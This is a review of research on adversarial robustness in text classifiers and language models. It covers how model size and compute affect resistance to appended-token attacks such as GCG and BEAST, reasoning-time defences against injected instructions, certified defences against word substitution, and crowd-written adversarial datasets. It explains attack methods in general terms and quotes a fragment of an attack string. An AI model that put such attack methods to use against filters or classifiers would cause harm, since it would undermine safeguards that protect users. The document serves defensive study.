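If larger models resist adversarial examples better, the problem might shrink by itself as developers build them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are more robust, using classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also varied how much computation the attacker and the defender could use.

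### The classifiers and the attacks

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of ten language models that differ almost only in size, since they share a design and were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The others, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, came from Qwen2.5, a newer family pretrained on far more text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 texts for each task.

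Two of the six tasks use ordinary texts, spam emails and IMDB reviews. In two others, the model decides which of two conversations shows the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. The last two use program-generated texts, and the model decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer. Only the Pythia models did these last two tasks. Even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of the emails correctly, but no model reached 75% on the conversations.

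All the attacks append a short string of tokens and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The simplest repeatedly tries 10 random tokens. GCG, a white-box attack, uses the gradient to improve 10 tokens step by step, and BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a string of 25 tokens. Each string is tailored to one text, unlike a universal trigger. The strings are usually gibberish. For example, one added to an automatic notice about a failed download begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

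The study assumes that such strings never change the correct label. This is true by design for the password and word-length tasks, whose instructions say to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other four tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. The assumption is safe for spam, since an advertisement for life insurance is still spam with ten strange tokens at the end. It is less safe for the conversations, where the string comes directly after the second assistant's last reply and a reader might take it as part of that reply. For example, one BEAST string there contains the words "They say you're too moronic".

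### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were often more robust, but not reliably. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference to robustness in comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

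Some of this irregularity is due to chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post about an earlier version of the study, reports that the random seed and the choice between copies of a model saved near the end of pretraining could each affect robustness more than a doubling of model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Two models that are equally accurate on unaltered texts can differ a lot under attack. An experiment with two or three model sizes and one training run for each can therefore easily show a false trend.

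*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that robustness rises with capacity, based on 21 language models that learned their task from examples in the prompt instead of through training. But it measures capacity mainly by the width of one internal component, not by the number of parameters. In one comparison, a model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more disturbance to its prompt than a model of the same width with 7 billion. Models that were less than 70% accurate on undisturbed prompts had almost no robustness, whatever their width. These results don't contradict those for trained classifiers, because both the setting and the measure of size differ.

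The attacker's budget had a much more regular effect than model size. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10} \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10} \kappa + b.$$

The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success. If $a$ were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds, which would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to about 67%. Howe and colleagues found that $a$ was usually smaller for larger models, so extra computation helped the attacker less, with exceptions such as BEAST on spam.

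### Fewer examples but more computation

The adversarial training started from the classifiers already trained on ordinary texts. Each round had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts, with the current model as the victim, and add the altered versions to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and from the 20,000 unaltered ones. From the fourth round on, 800 of them come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those on which the model's loss is high.
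3. Train on these texts, giving the altered ones their original labels.

The attack also grew stronger, from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because a weak attack would soon have found few mistakes. Adversarial examples make up a much larger share of the training texts here than in A2T, which adds at most one for every five original texts.

On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

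Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Training is usually estimated to take $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation for each example. The larger model would use less computation overall only if it needed less than a tenth of the examples, and the reduction was not that large.

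Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data for Pythia classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters to estimate how much training was needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10% or less. As model size $N$ increased, the number of training examples required fell in proportion to $N^{-0.42}$, while the computation required rose in proportion to $N^{0.60}$. A model ten times as large would therefore need about 38% as many examples and four times as much computation.

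Pretraining a Pythia model that is ten times as large takes ten times as much computation, but the computation needed for this kind of adversarial training grows more slowly. Adversarial training used about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% as much for the largest. A developer with the resources to pretrain a large model can therefore easily train it adversarially in this way.

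The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, and it may be too low. Howe and colleagues planned up to 60 rounds for small models and as few as 5 for large ones, and spread the increase in attack strength over the planned rounds. Small models therefore spent longer training on weak attacks, which probably increased the computing power they needed. Canale separately fitted the four smallest models, which had the same schedule, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval from −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low.

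Studies disagree on whether larger models gain more robustness from the same training. In the 2025 study, large models kept any advantage they had at the start but did not increase it. By contrast, *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports bigger gains for larger models such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large, along with some loss of clean accuracy. It used the word substitutions of TextFooler and A2T. The type of attack could explain the disagreement, but a few models of different designs are weak evidence about the effect of size.

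### New attacks and new positions

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks that differed from those in training.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end of the text | GCG with more search steps, at the end | Protection carries over at every size |
| GCG, at the end | BEAST, at the end | Protection carries over at every size |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through the text | Large models keep most of the protection; small ones improve slowly or stop improving |
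| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the start | No size is reliably protected |
| Random tokens, at the end | GCG, at the end | Success against small models falls from above 95% to below 75%; large models gain less |

When the string was moved a short way into the text, large models coped and small ones did not, though the size required depended on the task. Models with half a billion parameters were large enough for spam, but the Qwen2.5 model of that size failed on the harder harmlessness task. When the string was at the start of the text, even the largest models failed. That test was expensive, so it had only one training run per size, but Jia and Liang found a similar result when they moved the added sentence to the start of a paragraph. In both cases, the models seem to have learned, in part, where to expect the attack.

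The last row of the table reverses an earlier finding. The 2024 post reported that only large models benefited against GCG from training on random tokens, and suggested that they had learned a general rule, such as ignoring a strange ending. In the 2025 version, small models benefited more. Howe and colleagues suspect that seeing some strange endings is enough to correct small models' crudest mistakes, whereas large models need to see stronger attacks to improve. Canale found that GCG's success rate stayed above 10% against every model trained on random tokens. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

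Training on a strong attack therefore helps against weaker attacks that edit the same part of the text, but it may not help when the attacker changes something else. For the reward models that Tamber and colleagues tested, training on inserted content protected against swaps better than PGD training did, although training on swaps did little against inserted content.

### When attacker and defender both double their computation

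To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If a curve is a straight line with slope $s$, then

$$A = c\, D^{s},$$

where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is the attacker's, and $c$ depends on the model. With a slope of 1, doubling $D$ doubles $A$, so if both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%. Every slope in the experiment was below 1.

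Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. When the defender doubles the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needs $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times its previous computation to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubles has about 41% more than necessary, so the success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original computation, but the attacker needs only 32 times its own to keep up. The slope is even less favourable to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training.

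The slope compares how fast each side's computing power grows, not the total each side uses. The defender runs adversarial training once, whereas the attacker's figure is for a single text. Someone who wants to get a million spam messages past the filter with tailored strings has to run the attack separately for each message.

Even so, Howe and colleagues think that the defender could eventually have the advantage. The curves for larger models lie further up and to the left on the plot, which means that the attacker needs more computation for the same amount of adversarial training, and $c$ in the formula is larger. If the defender doubles $D$ and also moves to a larger model with a $c$ 1.5 times as high, the attacker needs 1.41 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 times as much computation, so doubling its own computation is no longer quite enough.

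That prediction assumes the curves will keep shifting in the same way beyond the largest models tested. The evidence for this shift is better for Pythia than for Qwen2.5, whose models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attack steps. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, since $D$ includes only adversarial training.

In practice, an attacker can also choose where to put the string. The plot covers attacks at the end of the text, and the same training did not reliably protect against attacks at the start. A defender could train on other positions too, but that would take more compute. However, GCG uses a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that more efficient methods, which alter a model's internal vectors instead of its text, might improve the slope for the defender.

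### Longer reasoning at test time

The classifiers in these experiments output a label immediately, whereas reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to mislead. In one set of tasks, the models had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers, and tried to make the model respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

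In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although in some it rose at first. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning does not require the developer to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make (the set $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max objective). It also tends to improve answers to ordinary questions. But it helped reliably only when the task and its rules were unambiguous, and attackers can try to make a model reason less.

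Open models show a similar effect. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave models a main instruction and a text that contained an unrelated second instruction. They explicitly told QwQ-32B in the prompt to ignore the second instruction, and it did so about 35% of the time when it could use 100 tokens for reasoning and about 75% of the time when it could use 16,000.

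The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unwanted content in the reasoning itself as a failure. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of cases without such content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability that at least one of $L$ tokens is harmful is at least

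$$1 - (1-p)^{L}.$$

If each token independently has a probability $p$ = 0.0001 of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters if an attacker can read the reasoning or if the model can act while it is still reasoning, but much less for a classifier that reveals only its final label.

For question answering, both the structure and the length of the reasoning can help. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (2025) tested a prompt that makes models reason in a structured way before they answer from reference texts, some of which an attacker has corrupted. Averaged over the models, the prompt raised the lowest accuracy under attack by 27.5 percentage points and reduced the highest attack success rate by 29.9 points. In most cases, accuracy with uncorrupted references hardly changed.

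Reasoning may work best in combination with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at test time helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that a model can reason usefully about an altered input only if the input's parts resemble what the model saw in training. Unlike adversarial training, which is done once, reasoning requires extra computation for every text, which adds up quickly for a filter that checks millions of messages.

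Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged the answers of nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than models without such reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence that relies on a model's confidence in its answers works for ordinary language models but failed for these, because long reasoning had made them overconfident.

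## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

A failed attack on a text shows only that one particular search found nothing. If the number of permitted changes is small, researchers can instead check every altered version, as Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their networks read film-review sentences one character at a time, and an attacker could replace up to three characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The short sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 such versions, and one test sentence has about 1.4 million.

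| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Texts labelled correctly in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Even after training on HotFlip examples, the network misclassified at least one version of about two thirds of the sentences that withstood the HotFlip attack. HotFlip missed far fewer of these failures when the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms, because each sentence had at most 5,136 versions. In that setting, the network classified 76.8% of sentences correctly under HotFlip and 74.6% correctly in every version.

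A certificate is a proof that no permitted word substitution can change the model's answer, obtained without running the model on every altered text. The network in the last row of the table was trained using a calculation that produces such proofs.

### What a certificate covers

The proof needs a fixed list of permitted substitutes. Let $S(x_i)$ be the list for the $i$-th word of a text $x$, including the word itself. A model $f$ is certifiably robust on $x$, whose correct label is $y$, if

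$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_i \in S(x_i) \text{ at every position } i.$$

The attacker may replace every word at once. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word at most eight substitutes, but the median IMDB review still had $10^{31}$ permitted versions, and the maximum was $10^{271}$.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a method proves that the model labels every permitted version correctly. It can underestimate the true share of texts on which the model is robust, since the method may fail to find a proof for some of them. If an attack uses only substitutes on the list, accuracy under attack can only overestimate the true share, which therefore lies between the two figures.

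### Interval bounds worked by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. For example, the review "great film" might allow only "superb" as a substitute for "great" and only "movie" for "film". The made-up word vectors are (3, 1) for "great", (4, 2) for "superb", (1, 1) for "film" and (2, 1) for "movie".

If the first word has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and the second $(b_1, b_2)$, the network computes

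$$z = a_1 - a_2 + b_1 - b_2 - 1.5.$$

It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is the score for "positive". The score for "negative" is always 0.3, to keep the arithmetic short.

1. **Draw a box around each word's options.** For the first word, $a_1$ lies between 3 and 4, and $a_2$ between 1 and 2. For the second, $b_1$ lies between 1 and 2, and $b_2$ is exactly 1.
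2. **Pass the boxes through the linear layer.** The lowest $z$ combines the lowest values of the numbers that the layer adds with the highest values of those it subtracts: 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The highest is 4 − 1 + 2 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5.
3. **Apply the ReLU to both ends.** The score for "positive" lies between 0 and 2.5.
4. **Compare the scores.** The lowest possible score for "positive" is 0, which is less than 0.3, so there is no certificate.

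Yet the model labels all four versions correctly. "Great film" and "superb film" both score 0.5, and the two versions with "movie" score 1.5. The bound is loose because the box for the first word includes the point (3, 2), which is not the vector of any word. Its first number comes from "great" and its second from "superb".

Later layers loosen the bounds further, because the intervals don't record that several numbers depend on the same words. For example, if two numbers are always equal and lie between 1 and 3, their difference is 0, but interval arithmetic only places it between −2 and 2.

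Training can tighten the bound. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\, L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}}(\theta, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss the intervals allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. Suppose this training moves "superb" to (3.2, 1.1). The lowest possible $z$ is now 3 − 1.1 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, so the review has a certificate. The lowest true score is still 0.5, but the bound is now only 0.1 below it.

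Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer to transform each word vector before they drew the boxes. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the IMDB reviews they used for tuning. They also started training with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them, because using full-sized boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy by about 5 points.

Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could change only a few symbols. A box would also include texts with every symbol changed, so they started with the region whose corners are the original text and all the texts with one change, then stretched it to cover two or three changes.

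### What the bounds achieve and what they cost

The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words, and for a simpler model that sums word vectors.

| Data and model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | On interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
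| SNLI, summed word vectors | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | On interval bounds | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the IMDB network trained on the bounds, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.8 points, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. The 0.1% certified accuracy for ordinary training is much less informative, because the bounds are very loose for a network that wasn't trained on them. Adding four random synonym versions of each review to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2% but certified accuracy only to 0.3%.

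Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI. The IMDB network underfit the data, labelling only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours.

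Depth is a more serious obstacle. An LSTM, which takes one step per word, had a certified accuracy of 63.0% on IMDB, compared with 74.2% for the CNN. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified figure for interval bound propagation (IBP) with BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to use.

### A vote over random synonyms

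Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the model's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the model classify each one, and returns the label with the most votes. The guarantee applies only to the label chosen by this vote, so it doesn't cover a single prediction from the model.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the copies by randomly replacing words with synonyms. Each word in a copy comes from a set of up to 100 words related to the original word. If an attacker changes "great" to "superb", the replacements come from the set for "superb" instead. The two sets overlap, so many of the copies could have come from either text, which limits how much the vote can change.

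Let $o_i$ be the smallest share of its set that the $i$-th word has in common with any of its permitted synonyms. If the attacker can replace every word, the share of votes for any label changes by at most

$$q = 1 - \prod_i o_i.$$

An attack might take $q$ from the leading label and add $q$ to the runner-up. The vote therefore cannot change if

$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} > 2q,$$

where $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are their shares of the vote on the original text.

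Suppose a review has five replaceable words, each with an overlap of 98%. Then $q = 1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$, and with two labels, the winning label needs more than 59.6% of the votes. With 20 replaceable words and overlaps of 95%, $q$ is about 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the prediction. SAFER can still certify long reviews because many words belong to small groups of synonyms. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, they all share the same set, so replacing one with another doesn't affect the vote.

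There are far too many possible copies to classify them all, so SAFER estimates the vote shares from a random sample, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%. Suppose the model classifies 62% of 1,000 sampled copies as "positive". By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true share is at least 57.2% with 99% confidence, which is below the 59.6% required for the five-word review. If the sample has 10,000 copies and the result is still 62%, the true share is at least 60.5%, which is enough. A certificate from IBP has no sampling error, but if IBP fails to certify an input, running the model more times doesn't help.

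Larger sets overlap more but produce copies that stray further from the original. Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off with a CNN on IMDB:

| Maximum words per set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

In the same experiment, Jia and colleagues' IBP method certified 79.7% of the reviews, more than the 74.2% they had reported. One likely reason is that the synonym lists differ. SAFER was only slightly ahead with the same kind of network, but reached 87.35% with BERT, to which IBP didn't apply. An ordinary BERT had 91% clean accuracy, which TextFooler reduced to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER with a CNN certified only 24.9%, and IBP 14.0%.

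Clean accuracy can also fall further than Ye and colleagues found. The causal-intervention paper reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when SAFER was set to favour robustness, and attributes the drop to chains of synonyms that connect unrelated words. The paper's own smoothing method had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

### A vote over masked copies

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them. Each copy of the input text has a different random selection of words hidden, and the model classifies what remains. Changes to a few words can't affect a copy in which all of those words are hidden. The proof needs no synonym list and also covers misspellings, but it holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of words.

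The simplest version of the argument counts the unaffected copies. Suppose a text has $L$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{L-d}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}}.$$

No label can gain or lose more than a share $\Delta$ of the vote, so a label with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the vote keeps its majority.

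For a 41-word news text with 4 words visible and 5 changed, $\Delta$ is about 0.42, so the winner needs about 92% of the vote. If 20 words were visible, only about 3% of the copies would hide all five changes, and no certificate would be possible. The model must therefore classify a text from very few words.

Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the AG's News texts against any change to five words, but only against changes to two words for the film reviews in SST-2. Those reviews are shorter, and a few visible words probably reveal a news topic more reliably than a reviewer's opinion. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to ranking search results.

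### Bounds on how fast the output changes

Two more recent methods limit a model's sensitivity to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix $M$ that satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Here $F_i$ is the $i$-th output of the part of the network in question, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th number in its input. If a substitution shifts the input by $\delta$, that output changes by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. For example, if the limits $M_{ij}$ are 0.2 and 0.1 and the shifts are 0.5 and 0.3, the output changes by at most 0.13. Training adds the sum of the entries of $M$ to the loss to make the model less sensitive. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a type of model that carries a running summary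 through the text.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. They cover CNNs and LSTMs. Their limit on the change in an output is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|,$$

where $T$ contains the bounds on the second derivatives. As a guarantee, this is no improvement. $M$ already bounds the first derivatives everywhere, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself, and the second can only make it looser. Any benefit has to come from the effect of the extra penalty on training.

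Both papers report high "certified robust accuracy", but the figures measure accuracy under the PSO attack, not the share of texts with a proof of robustness. A certificate would require computing the bound for each test text and comparing it with the correct label's lead over the other labels. For LSTMs, the bound also covers only one step of the network. The 2026 method computes it only for the last step in each reading direction, which by itself doesn't limit the effect of changing a word near the start of a review.

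The 2026 figures have a further problem. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, while the other methods' figures, which are identical to those in the 2025 paper, appear to count all test texts. Multiplying by clean accuracy puts the CNN results on roughly the same basis:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under PSO | Approximate share of all test texts |
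|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| | Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Ordinary | 72.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| | IBP | 63.1% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| | Growth bound matrix | 72.8% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |

After this correction, S-GBT does worse than the 2025 method in every comparison in the paper, including those with LSTMs and other attacks. The 2025 method looks useful for training because it resisted these attacks better than IBP and kept its clean accuracy. But IBP's accuracy can come with a proof for each text, and HotFlip's misses show how much such a proof can matter.

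### Whether the guarantees reach large models

IBP and the growth bounds don't provide guarantees for current large language models. Huang and colleagues tested IBP only on shallow networks. Bouri and Saoud report results with BERT, but they use it to supply vectors to a smaller network, and their bound covers only that network. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for all the other words, and the proof doesn't limit that change.

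Randomised smoothing can in principle certify a model of any size, including one available only through an online service. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version for large language models that masks some words, replaces them with similar ones, and takes a vote over the model's answers to the altered copies. The main difficulty is the amount of computation, since a vote may take thousands of runs of the model for a single text. A large model must also give the same answer on most of the altered copies, so it can't be assumed to match BERT's certified accuracy.

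### What the synonym list leaves out and lets in

A proof of robustness to listed synonyms does not cover other changes. Bouri and Saoud compare several BERT defences on IMDB under TextFooler, which chooses substitutes by its own method. *Text-CRS* (2023) is another smoothing method, designed for a wider range of text attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
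| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| SAFER | 93.5% | 9.5% |
| RanMASK | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bound matrix | 92.1% | 90.6% |

SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35% in its own experiment but only 9.5% accuracy here. The proof could still be correct, because it covers only substitutions from SAFER's own lists. Those lists contain words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler normally accepts 0.7 and uses different constraints. RanMASK's certificates cover changes to a few words, and TextFooler can change many more in a long review.

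The ranking is less certain. The result for undefended BERT matches the one in the earlier comparison of eleven defences, so Bouri and Saoud probably took the first three rows from there. The last two come from tests on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings. They could also be too high if a defence gives the attack less useful feedback, as SAFER's majority vote did on AG's News.

Adding more words to the list would cover more attacks, but it would make proofs harder to find and let in more false synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving every word the same vector as its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, which would make the model robust automatically. They found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", would then share one vector.

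A single false synonym can also make a certificate guarantee the wrong answer. A certificate treats every word on the substitution list as harmless, but human judges have found many substitutions that change a text's meaning. If the list for "riveting" includes "baffling", a model can be certified on "a riveting ride" only if it also classifies "a baffling ride" as praise.

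## Evidence from text that people wrote to fool a model

People who write a new text to fool a model can use any trick they can think of, such as an unusual idiom or a date that the reader has to work out, whereas attack programs start from an existing text and make only the changes that a programmer has allowed. The writers also have far more freedom than the crowd workers in Mozes and colleagues' laboratory task, who could only replace single words. Most projects that collect such texts work in a loop. A person writes a text with a particular label in mind, and the current model classifies it. If the model gets it wrong, other people check the label. The researchers add the confirmed failures to the training data, train a new model and start another round against it.

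### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to fool a natural language inference model. Each worker received a short passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a sentence for which that label would be correct. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each try and kept writing until the model chose a wrong label or the tries ran out (5 in the first round, 10 later). Two other workers then judged each apparent model error, and a third broke ties.

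One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions |
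| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 3.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| RoBERTa's test accuracy, ordinary training data | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa's test accuracy, with all three rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

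The checks were necessary because they confirmed only 62% of the apparent failures in the first round and about half in the last two. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the disagreements come from the writer's errors. Training on unchecked texts also improved the model much less than training on the same number of confirmed ones. After training on unchecked texts from the later rounds, accuracy was no better than guessing, which is 33% with three labels. An expert who examined 500 development examples from each round found a debatable label in only 3% to 4% of them.

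Adding the adversarial data left accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged (92.7% before, 92.6% after) and did not lower it on MNLI. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples, accuracy on development examples rose from 26.1% to 42.9% for round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3. The gain on the adversarial tests therefore wasn't just due to having more data.

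It is less clear what the model learned from them. A version of RoBERTa given only the worker's sentence, without the passage, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only 2.6 and 1.6 points lower than the version given both. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test is, but it also means much of the gain could come from the way crowd workers phrase true and false sentences. Little of the gain comes from the habits of individual workers, since accuracy was only slightly lower on texts by people who had written none of the training examples (49.7%, compared with 53.7% overall).

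The workers' tricks changed as the models improved. Reasoning about numbers and dates occurred in 38% of the first-round sample but 10% of the third, while the share of examples that needed outside facts rose from 53% to 63%. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later classified the complete development sets by hand in finer detail in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. In 2019, when models were far weaker than those of 2026, the best overall accuracy was 55.1%, from a model called XLNet.

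### A randomised comparison for question answering

Bartolo and colleagues applied the method to question answering in 2020. People wrote questions about passages while BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa tried to answer them. Training on these questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, but the size of the gain depended on which model had been attacked and which was being trained.

It was still unclear whether the attack was responsible or whether these writers and passages differed in other ways. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions against BERT, against a similar model, ELECTRA, or with no model present. All three groups received the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages through the interface of Dynabench, a platform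 for collecting examples against live models. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled the model. The second came from all the group's questions, whether or not they had fooled it. The third came from the workers who saw no model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

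| Test questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo, written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Bartolo, written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Bartolo, written against BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
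| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first four tests, which people had also written to fool a model, but hurt on the last three. The harm was more widespread when Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead of RoBERTa. Training BERT on the ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 existing datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them.

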